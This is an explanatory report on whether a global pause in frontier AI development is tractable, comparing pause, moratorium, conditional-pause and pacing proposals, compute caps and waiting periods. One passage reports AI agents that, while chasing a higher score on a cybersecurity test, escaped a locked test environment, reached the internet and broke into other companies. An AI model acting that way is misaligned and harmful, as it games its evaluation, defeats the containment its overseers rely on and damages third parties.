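# Tractability of a Global AI Development Pause

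## What a pause would stop, and what "tractable" means

A global AI development pause is a proposed worldwide halt, for a fixed or open-ended period, to training AI models more capable than those that already exist. It concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them, most of which are American. People who want a halt fear that these companies are making AI more powerful faster than anyone is learning to control it. Under most versions, existing chatbots would keep working, and so would narrow tools such as software that looks for cancer in medical scans. Some versions would stop a single kind of computation for six months, while others would stop nearly everything an AI company does for as long as necessary.

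### How companies make a frontier model, and where a limit could act

Before building a new model, researchers train many small ones to test designs, mixtures of data and training methods. These experiments produce algorithmic progress, which means better methods that give the same capability for less computing power. If a pause allowed this research to continue, every company would have better methods when the pause ended. One way to limit the research is to ration computing power. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), suggests that the US government make companies spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on running existing models for outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves about 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100% would turn the rule into a pause, because no computing power would remain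 for training. Even then, the group expects that companies might generate training data in advance and that engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

The company then carries out the large training run. It passes an enormous amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, while a program changes the numbers until the network predicts the data well. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Most pause proposals set a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations. That is a third of the training compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Monitoring would begin at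 10^22 operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about a week. Separate articles would restrict research into better algorithms, for the reason just given.

After the large training run, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, reward it for solving problems that a computer can check, and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The draft treaty sets a separate limit on post-training, 10^23 operations, aimed at models that already exist. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, and no government can recall them, but a government could still prevent the large post-training runs that would make them much stronger.

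The company's own staff then use the model, often well before the public sees it, partly to build the next one. When each new model speeds up work on the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly for this reason. A limit at this point could be a waiting period. In the AI Futures Project's example, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help with AI research.

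Release comes last, when customers get access and the company starts to earn its money back. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants an international agency to approve each release as well as each large training run. Limiting release alone would not address much of what worries people, because the company would still have the stronger model on its own machines. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and no customer was involved.

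### The open letter of March 2023

Most people first heard of the idea through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter the nonprofit published on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while other AI research continued. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check.

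The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company made the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Decoder also listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, and three people from Google's AI company DeepMind. A copy the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May 2023 had 27,565 names. The total later reached 31,810, so the great majority signed within six weeks.

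No leading company stopped training in response to the letter, but it did start an argument, in which the six-month pause found little support. Later that year Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing, among people who all thought AI dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find one participant to argue for the letter's own request, though many of them had signed it. They had treated it as a compromise that let them show support for something similar. They objected partly because most of them thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for the next big run anyway, so the halt would not delay them. Once it ended, the companies would resume the same race with better chips.

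Looking back from September 2026, Amodei raises a different objection, that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI goes wrong, so extra time then would have been of little use. Amodei thinks this has changed, and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

### Four proposals that share the word

The 2023 letter is the best-known call for a short halt, meaning one with an end date or at least a specific task to finish. Short halts still have supporters, including the AI Futures Project, which would use one as a stopgap while the government sets up something more lasting. A single company can also halt on its own. Axios reported that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, told an interviewer that the July break-in forced the company to pause its own model training.

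An indefinite moratorium would start now and last until its supporters' conditions hold. PauseAI wants one on systems beyond GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control, and says nobody should ever train them if the safety problem is never solved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, wants an immediate halt, and David Abecassis of its governance team describes the team's example of an international agreement to enforce one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute stopped asking for a temporary pause and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban should stay until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will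 be safe and controllable, and strong public support. In an Asia Times article, one signatory explicitly contrasted this with the 2023 request for a temporary pause. The statement has gathered 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 letter, and its early signatories included five Nobel laureates, by the count in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

The broadest proposed moratorium came from civil society groups on 29 September 2026. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text. The groups want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier models, companies to stop deploying them as well, and investors to withhold their money. Their five conditions for lifting the moratorium include independent certification before release, disclosure of companies' safety spending,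 and criminal liability for executives. An official could check whether conditions like these had been met. Nobody has yet said how to tell when a "broad scientific consensus" has been reached, which a government might reasonably want to know before signing up.

Some proposed moratoria would keep companies out of frontier development but let it continue in one place. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Miotti and Wasil under which only a single multinational consortium could develop models above 10^24 operations, and a similar one by Bilge, which has a joint laboratory and a threshold of 10^23.

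In a conditional pause, training goes on as usual until a stated danger sign appears, and only then does it halt. This differs from a moratorium that ends on certain conditions, where the halt comes first. Conditional pauses are modelled on the "if-then commitment", a promise that takes effect if testers find a specified dangerous ability in a model. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments in the journal *Science*. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the idea to an agreement between countries, which should include at least the United States and China. Members would halt any potentially unsafe training on their territory once AI came too close to escaping human control. Governments that disagree about how near the danger is could both sign such a treaty today. They would need to agree beforehand on who measures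 the danger and how, because there may be little time to argue once the sign appears. Some companies have promised a version of this for themselves; *Pause For Thought* mentions OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind, "with varying levels of believability".

Pacing, the newest of the four, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The term spread through a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed by the time Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* in July 2026. By one count that he quotes, the signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they included several chief scientists and Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, and Mowshowitz stresses that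 they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Amodei and Altman have since backed pacing itself, while other technology leaders have objected to it.

The line between pacing AI and pausing it is not entirely firm, although supporters of pacing often say that they do not want a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But a pacing rule can be more or less strict, as the AI Futures Project's compute shares show, and under the strictest version no company trains anything. Some pause proposals have also become stricter without any change in their terms. In 2023, a ban on training anything beyond GPT-4 would have blocked only the next step, but companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so the same ban would now forbid ordinary work on every leading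 model.

### Tractability and opportunity cost

Tractability is how much closer to a goal an extra unit of effort or money brings us. Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same people, money and political attention.

Suppose the parents at a village school want fewer children hurt on the road outside, and have a hundred free evenings this year to work on it. They could campaign for a bypass, which would take away nearly all the traffic but needs money from the national government, or for a pedestrian crossing, which the local council can approve. Say that spending all the evenings on one campaign would raise the chance of a bypass from 2% to 3%, or the chance of a crossing from 20% to 70%. The crossing is much more tractable, because the same effort raises its chance by fifty percentage points instead of one. If the parents choose the bypass, the opportunity cost is the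 fifty-point increase in the chance of a crossing.

The parents might still be right to choose the bypass. If it would prevent a hundred times as many injuries as the crossing, raising its chance of being built by one percentage point is worth more than raising the crossing's by fifty. Tractability is also different from the chance of success. If the ministry had already decided to build the bypass, success would be nearly certain, but the parents' efforts would add nothing.

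There are three questions about a pause: whether it would be good, whether it could happen, and whether working for it is the best use of effort. People often answer one when asked another. Amodei answers the first two together when he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". *Pause For Thought* reports that participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about whether a pause could work and whether a working one would help. Someone could consistently think that a pause would be good and could happen, but that one more campaigner would do more for safety in a laboratory or a regulator's office.

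This report covers whether a pause could happen and whether working for one is the best use of effort. The danger of AI matters here only because it determines how small a gain in the probability of a pause would still be worth the effort, just as the number of injuries determined how small a gain would be worth the parents' hundred evenings.

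## From an imagined stop button to actions people can take

On 15 August 2023, Yanni Kyriacos's post *Am I taking crazy pills?* asked why people who feared that AI could wipe out humanity were not pushing for an indefinite pause. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing where money and effort do the most good. A user called Larks answered the next day that most of these people would probably press a "magic global pause button" if they had one, but that this is very different from thinking that campaigning for a pause is the best use of their time. Zach Stein-Perlman agreed with Larks the same day and gave two reasons for not campaigning: a pause did not look tractable, and a campaign that partly succeeded might well do harm.

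Kyriacos wanted to hear more about tractability. On 20 August Stein-Perlman replied: "Pushing a magic button would be easy; affecting the real world is hard." Stein-Perlman added that someone who favours a slowdown should still check whether any tractable interventions exist, and what other work people would have to give up to pursue them.

Someone who would press a button to pause AI development still has to decide whether to work for a pause. No such button exists, so they can only take actions such as writing to a legislator or designing a way to inspect data centres, each with its own tractability and opportunity cost. To decide, they have to name an action and estimate what it would change.

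None of this shows that there are no good actions to take. Stein-Perlman said, without giving examples, that others had already looked for proposals and failed, and invited Kyriacos to be more specific about who would pause and under what rules. That is a fair question for a campaigner, and some have since answered it in detail.

Imagining a button also skips most of what people disagree about. The button stops every company, even unwilling ones, keeps them stopped, and changes nothing else. In practice, some government has to give the order, another may refuse to, and a new president can cancel an agreement. Factories might also go on making chips during a pause, and a different company might take the lead. *We're not ready*, another essay on the forum, is structured like Stein-Perlman's reply. Its author writes, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now", and would stop even the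 building of more AI hardware, but is much less sure that a partial pause would be good.

### Anthropic's statements of June and December 2026

Three years later, one of the companies that would have to stop took a similar position. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic said that slowing AI down to gain time would "likely be a good thing" if anyone could do it effectively. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing, and expected to do so itself if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic said that one company could stop immediately, but that this would achieve much less because it would mostly change who was in front. The Straits Times ran the headline *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), but Anthropic had asked for the ability to pause, and promised research and meetings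 to help create it.

Anthropic lists several problems that the idea of a stop button leaves out. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Someone would have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many ordinary uses, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that countries can solve such problems. But it says that such regimes took decades to build and that there isn't that much time.

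Amodei went a little further in a post on X on Sunday 6 December. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that they should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he put the chances of this at "very low", especially of keeping it in place for long, "but we should try". He considered a global slowdown more realistic. In his scenario, democracies would regulate their own companies strictly and hold China back with export controls on chips, better laboratory security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). China would also slow itself down a bit, because AI threatens the Communist Party's control, and the two sides would negotiate a few limited agreements.

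Six days earlier, Amodei had called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a pause that verifiably bound China would remove that reason. He was probably talking about two different pauses, one that America might end up with and one that resembles the imagined stop button, though he may have changed his mind in those six days.

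A promise to stop if everyone else does requires someone to judge whether they have. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that getting a company to make such a promise is any easier than getting it to pause. To keep the promise, managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do. Irving would prefer one company to stop first, on its own terms, and resume training if nobody followed.

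Nobody with the power to start a global pause has offered to do so. The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's proposal with a general call for global governance of AI, and that President Trump has rejected calls for a pause, arguing that it would give China an edge.

### Multiplying the steps

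A pause needs several things to go right, and a rough way to estimate its chances is to multiply the probabilities of each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 0.5 chance that experts find a limit that would really slow AI down, a 0.3 chance that the US government would impose it, a 0.3 chance that China would agree to it, and a 0.5 chance that inspectors could detect cheating. If the four are independent, the chance of all of them is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 2%.

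Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crisis, such as an AI system that causes a disaster and is hard to shut down, and that each step has a 0.8 chance of happening in a crisis. To keep each step's overall chance the same as before, its chance without a crisis has to be lower. For American action, the overall chance of 0.3 requires a 0.175 chance without a crisis, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.3.

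| Step | Overall | In a crisis (20%) | No crisis (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find a limit that works | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.425 |
| The United States imposes it | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.175 |
| China agrees | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.175 |
| Inspectors can detect cheating | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.425 |
| All four | about 9% | about 41% | about 0.6% |

The total is 0.2 × 0.41 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 9%. This is roughly four times the first answer, although no single step has become more likely overall. The total is higher because the four steps are no longer independent, and a crisis makes all of them more likely together. In this example, about 95% of the chance of a pause comes from the worlds with a crisis.

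I would not put much weight on the 9% either. A crisis might make politicians willing within a week, but it cannot produce a working inspection method that quickly. If a crisis leaves the two technical steps at 0.5, the total drops to about 4%. If earlier work has already raised detection to 0.8, the total goes back up to about 6%. So preparation could matter a lot even if it has no visible effect for years.

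A shared cause can build gradually. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes a scenario in which public distrust of AI keeps growing, mainly because of jobs, until politicians slow the companies down. One step can also bring about another. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) responds to the word "infeasible" by proposing that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American companies would start again only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. If the signal works, American action raises the chance of Chinese agreement, so it is wrong to multiply the two probabilities as if they were independent.

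But China might instead see an American pause as a chance to catch up. In that case, success at one step would make another less likely, and the true figure would be below 2%. A crisis could have the same effect if, for example, a military clash involving AI left the two governments more frightened of AI but less willing to trust each other.

Anybody can make a project look hopeless by splitting it into more steps, since ten steps with a 0.7 chance each have only about a 3% chance of all succeeding.

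### The case that a pause is feasible

PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* gives the campaigners' answer. It argues that governments could track AI chips much as they track nuclear materials, because production depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and Nvidia designs the leading ones. The paper also cites polls in which almost 70% of people support a pause and more than 60% support a treaty banning AI as capable as humans, and it lists treaties that restrained other technologies. PauseAI expects accidents and mass unemployment to win over people who would not consider a pause now, and wants campaigners to have proposals ready when that happens. This strategy fits the calculation above fairly well.

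Other parts have aged badly. PauseAI says a ban in the United States alone, or even just in California, would be enough for a while because China seems far behind. Lifland, who also wants a pause, thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. PauseAI also says campaigners do not face many companies that can lobby, or products that people already use and enjoy. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public on Nasdaq in November, which makes this claim hard to maintain.

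### The case that a pause is impossible

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk for many years, takes the opposite view. It treats the danger as serious but argues that no rational government could stick to a pause. According to the essay, a pause would need four conditions, none of which holds: the game between rivals must continue indefinitely, they must be able to verify compliance, pausing must be the rational choice, and uncertainty must favour caution.

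The first condition comes from the folk theorem, a result in game theory. Rivals who interact repeatedly can keep cooperating because each would lose more from the collapse of future cooperation than it would gain by cheating today. But whoever builds superintelligence first might end the game for good, and so would have no future cooperation to lose. The essay says the theorem requires some chance that the game lasts forever, which is an overstatement. In the standard version, players can cooperate even if every round has a 1% chance of being the last, which makes the game certain to end eventually. The author partly concedes this in a footnote and makes a better argument there, which is that a player chooses to end this game and benefits from doing so.

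On verification, the essay points out that everyone would notice a nuclear attack within minutes, whereas a forbidden AI project could look like ordinary research until it succeeded. The third and fourth conditions depend on minimax regret, a rule for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities. It means finding the most you could regret each option, then picking the option where that is smallest. For example, a country that pauses while a rival secretly continues might end up 100 points worse off than if it had raced, while a country caught cheating might lose 10. The worst regret is then 100 for pausing and 10 for cheating, so the rule favours cheating, however unlikely it is that the rival cheats.

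The weak point is the assumption that the winner benefits. A commenter under the essay objects that the AI itself might win, and the cheat would then lose along with everyone else. If cheating could lead to human extinction, and a government counts that as a loss of 200, the worst regret becomes 200 for cheating and stays at 100 for pausing, so the same rule now favours the pause. The author accepts that the model assumes winning is worth something, but replies that rivals still could not verify each other's compliance. The author adds that those most likely to cheat are the most reckless, who would cut every corner to get there first.

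That reply is good, and it also shows that the title is overstated. The essay supports a narrower claim, that a pause will not hold if governments expect to control whatever they build and cannot catch each other cheating. Scientists can change the first condition by producing evidence about whether anyone can control such systems, and engineers can change the second by building better means of detection. If the essay had proved a pause impossible, neither kind of work could help make one hold.

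### When "infeasible" makes itself true

The feasibility of a pause depends partly on how many people push for it, which depends partly on how feasible they think it is. Suppose a thousand people would each campaign for a pause if they expected at least 300 others to join. If they all expect only 50, nobody campaigns and their pessimism seems justified, even though all thousand would have campaigned if they had expected 500.

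Something like this may have happened among the people Kyriacos was writing to. Asked for evidence that they opposed a pause, Kyriacos cited how little they discussed it and the "dismal success rate" of grant applications to campaign for one. A funder who thinks pause work is hopeless turns down the applications, and a few years later the lack of results seems to confirm that view. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mocks a related habit among people who spent fifteen years on the absurdly ambitious project of making superhuman AI safe, found it hard, and still dismissed stopping AI because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. The essay advises starting from "probably" when asked whether to try slowing some AI research, and thinking for a decent while before rejecting the idea.

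PauseAI argues more bluntly that overconfidence in our own powerlessness can only act as a self-fulfilling prophecy. I think this is right about some steps and wrong about others. Campaigners, funders, company heads and governments all watch each other, so expectations strongly affect whether they act. When Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he is partly predicting his own decision, since his company is among those that would have to agree. But optimism does not make a hidden data centre easier to find. And the objection attributed to Trump is that a pause would help China, which he could still believe no matter how many people thought a pause was possible.

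Even where expectations matter, a single campaigner may not be able to shift them. In the example of the thousand people, someone who goes out alone achieves nothing, but someone who persuades 300 others to commit publicly to joining if enough people do might achieve a lot. So a person's choice of action matters, as well as how hopeful they are.

### Actions that help without a pause

Kyriacos also complained that Stein-Perlman seemed to want an "immediately perfect strategy" or nothing. Kyriacos thought a modest success would show that campaigners had found a method they could scale up. Stein-Perlman partly agreed, and was fairly keen on early successes that lead towards global monitoring of computing power, or towards outside oversight of training runs with tests for dangerous abilities, but worried that most of the pause movement's early successes would lead to neither. *On restraining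 AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful, arguing that even limited or temporary restraint can help significantly, though it accepts that the trade-offs could count against the options actually available.

Lifland's group used a model to estimate what limited success might achieve. If the United States required companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, starting in January 2027, the group estimates that AI would take over all of that research about two months later. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Both figures are medians and highly uncertain. These delays are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from a global pause, but they don't require China's agreement.

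PauseAI also claims that campaigning has side benefits. Telling the public and politicians about the risks could bring money and people into safety research, and campaigners' demands make milder proposals look reasonable. These benefits are plausible, but PauseAI gives no measurements of them, and a campaign could also put people off, as PauseAI warns. It still urges readers who think a pause is quite unlikely to join, unless they doubt the biggest risks or have "better strategies". Many of the people Kyriacos was addressing thought they had better strategies, so their decision depends on how pause work compares with the alternatives.

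## What would have to be limited to slow AI progress

A pause requires first choosing what to stop. Most proposals since the 2023 letter have chosen large training runs, but it is not clear that stopping them would slow AI progress much. The policy writer Anton Leicht finds talk of pacing similarly vague. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he complains that "no one knows what that means" and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has prepared a better one.

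In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project argue that a rule can slow AI progress only by reducing its inputs or making companies use them less efficiently. These inputs include training compute, compute for experiments, and the labour of human and AI researchers. A halt to large training runs reduces training compute but allows researchers to keep working.

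### Progress outside the largest training runs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 with data that AI companies rarely share, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan also predicts that, as AI makes researchers more productive, a company that puts no limit on its own research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single run, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

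California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models under their AI safety laws. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks this threshold alone would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has urged legislators to lower it to 10^25, although McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

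Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may be exceptions. In a LessWrong discussion under backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that they could still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan also thinks computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

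Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without a better large training run to build on. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training begins. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had nearly the same loss, and scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the same index. A ban on large training runs would have left companies free to make much of this progress, unless it also covered post-training, as the draft treaty does.

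### A cap on training compute

An inspector can check a cap on training compute by estimating the number of operations in a run from how many chips the developer used, how fast they run and for how long. The cap restricts any company, government or university that wants to exceed it, but not smaller projects. A developer could cheat by splitting a run into pieces and reporting each as a separate project, or by distilling a larger model into a smaller one. A developer can also wait for better methods and then legally train a more capable model within the cap.

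*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, one hundredth of what the model takes today. The model could be trained within that limit after about 2.6 years, unless the treaty's separate restrictions on research slowed the gains.

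The result depends heavily on how fast research goes:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After three years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 years |

Governments could instead lower the cap every year. To keep up with sixfold annual gains, they would have to cut it from 10^26 operations to 4.6 × 10^23 within three years. About 740 Nvidia H100 chips could perform that many operations in a week, so the cap would apply to many organisations that nobody now considers frontier developers.

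The sixfold estimate is uncertain. It dates from 2025, before AI did as much of the research as it does now. The testing organisation METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, though capability scores have not sped up to match. However, some methods help only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. Davidson thinks such effects probably would not do much to stop AI from rapidly improving itself. But a company training under a low cap might gain less from new methods than the sixfold figure implies, and the cap would then remain effective for longer than the table suggests.

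A limit on experiments might also slow the gains themselves. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that new methods come from experiments, which need computing power. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, task length does too. However, the model assumes that AI researchers cannot set off runaway progress in software without more chips, and many supporters of a pause worry most about that possibility.

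The forum user backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would let everyone share algorithmic advances because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods need a third as many, a developer copying it would still need 10^26.

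### An AI R&D compute cap

An AI R&D compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, the capped work includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training itself, and running AI agents that help with any of these. The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it and which code and data it used. It would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them.

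In their example of a company under no limit, capabilities work takes 66% of the computing power, counting the customer traffic that the company later trains on. In the paced version it takes 20%, and the share that serves customers rises to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI improves itself very quickly, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

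A percentage cap does not limit the total amount of research. If a company cuts capabilities work from 66% to 15% but quadruples its number of chips, it can still do about 90% as much of that work as before. A government that wanted progress to stay slow would have to keep lowering the percentage or restrict the supply of chips.

California legislators are considering an R&D compute cap and a waiting period. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examined it the next day in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and gave advice on it to one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. The cap would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. It would start on 1 April 2027, but the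 bill does not yet give a percentage.

Even as supporters, Lifland and colleagues find several ways around the cap:

- A company might do its research with models trained on fewer than 10^25 operations, which the bill exempts.
- It could choose the way of counting operations that makes its research share look smallest.
- Startups could do research with a frontier company's models without using up its allowance, and the results could find their way back to it.

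The bill would not require independent checks of the compute figures until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins.

Companies could also relabel capabilities work as safety work, since the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026) acknowledge in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest answer would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower definition, which leaves companies computing power for safety research and lets outsiders keep using the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt real capabilities research.

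Good records of how AI companies use their computing power would help. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how Anthropic divides its computing power, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on their proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. They worry most about companies that use outside chips or misclassify their research, partly because this can happen without anyone deliberately lying.

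A company could also get more computing power for safety research by taking it from customers instead of from capabilities research. The economist Li Gan compares these two sources in a mathematical model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In one calculation, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Early safety research with computing power taken from customers cuts this to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. If the model is roughly right, extra safety research at full speed could provide much of the benefit people expect from a slowdown. But the model assumes that more computing power reliably produces safety knowledge, which people who want a long pause doubt.

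### A waiting period

Amodei would make companies wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and would let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially. An inspector would need to know when the model's weights last changed and what staff have used it for since. Under SB 27, a company could still train the new model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work during the wait, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Because the rule covers use inside the company, it also applies to unreleased models. In November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186 on its capability index, compared with 179 for Fable 5.2, its best public model.

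A fixed wait between models slows progress most when progress is fastest. Suppose a company takes six months to build each new model and must then wait three months before starting the next. The wait lengthens the cycle from six months to nine. If AI later cuts the work to one month, the same wait lengthens the cycle from one month to four. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the company would keep working with its older models during the wait.

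A freeze is a similar rule that bans the use of any model above a chosen capability level in AI research. Unlike a waiting period, which lets companies use better models as time passes, a freeze keeps the level fixed until somebody raises it.

Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of small upgrades and argue that none of them was significant. Under SB 27, it could also use new models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues think one of these could probably already outperform the older, larger models that the company could use after waiting several months. That seems a little strong. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, making up for a tenfold difference in training compute would take about fifteen months. Their claim would hold only if progress were faster than that or the older models were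 not far above the 10^25 line. Another gap is that startups could use a company's newest model for AI research without waiting.

### How much time the limits might buy

The AI Futures Project estimates such delays with a computer model of recursive self-improvement, in which AI gradually takes over AI research. The group reports delays to two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research and development. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

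| Limit | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 3.5 to 5 months |

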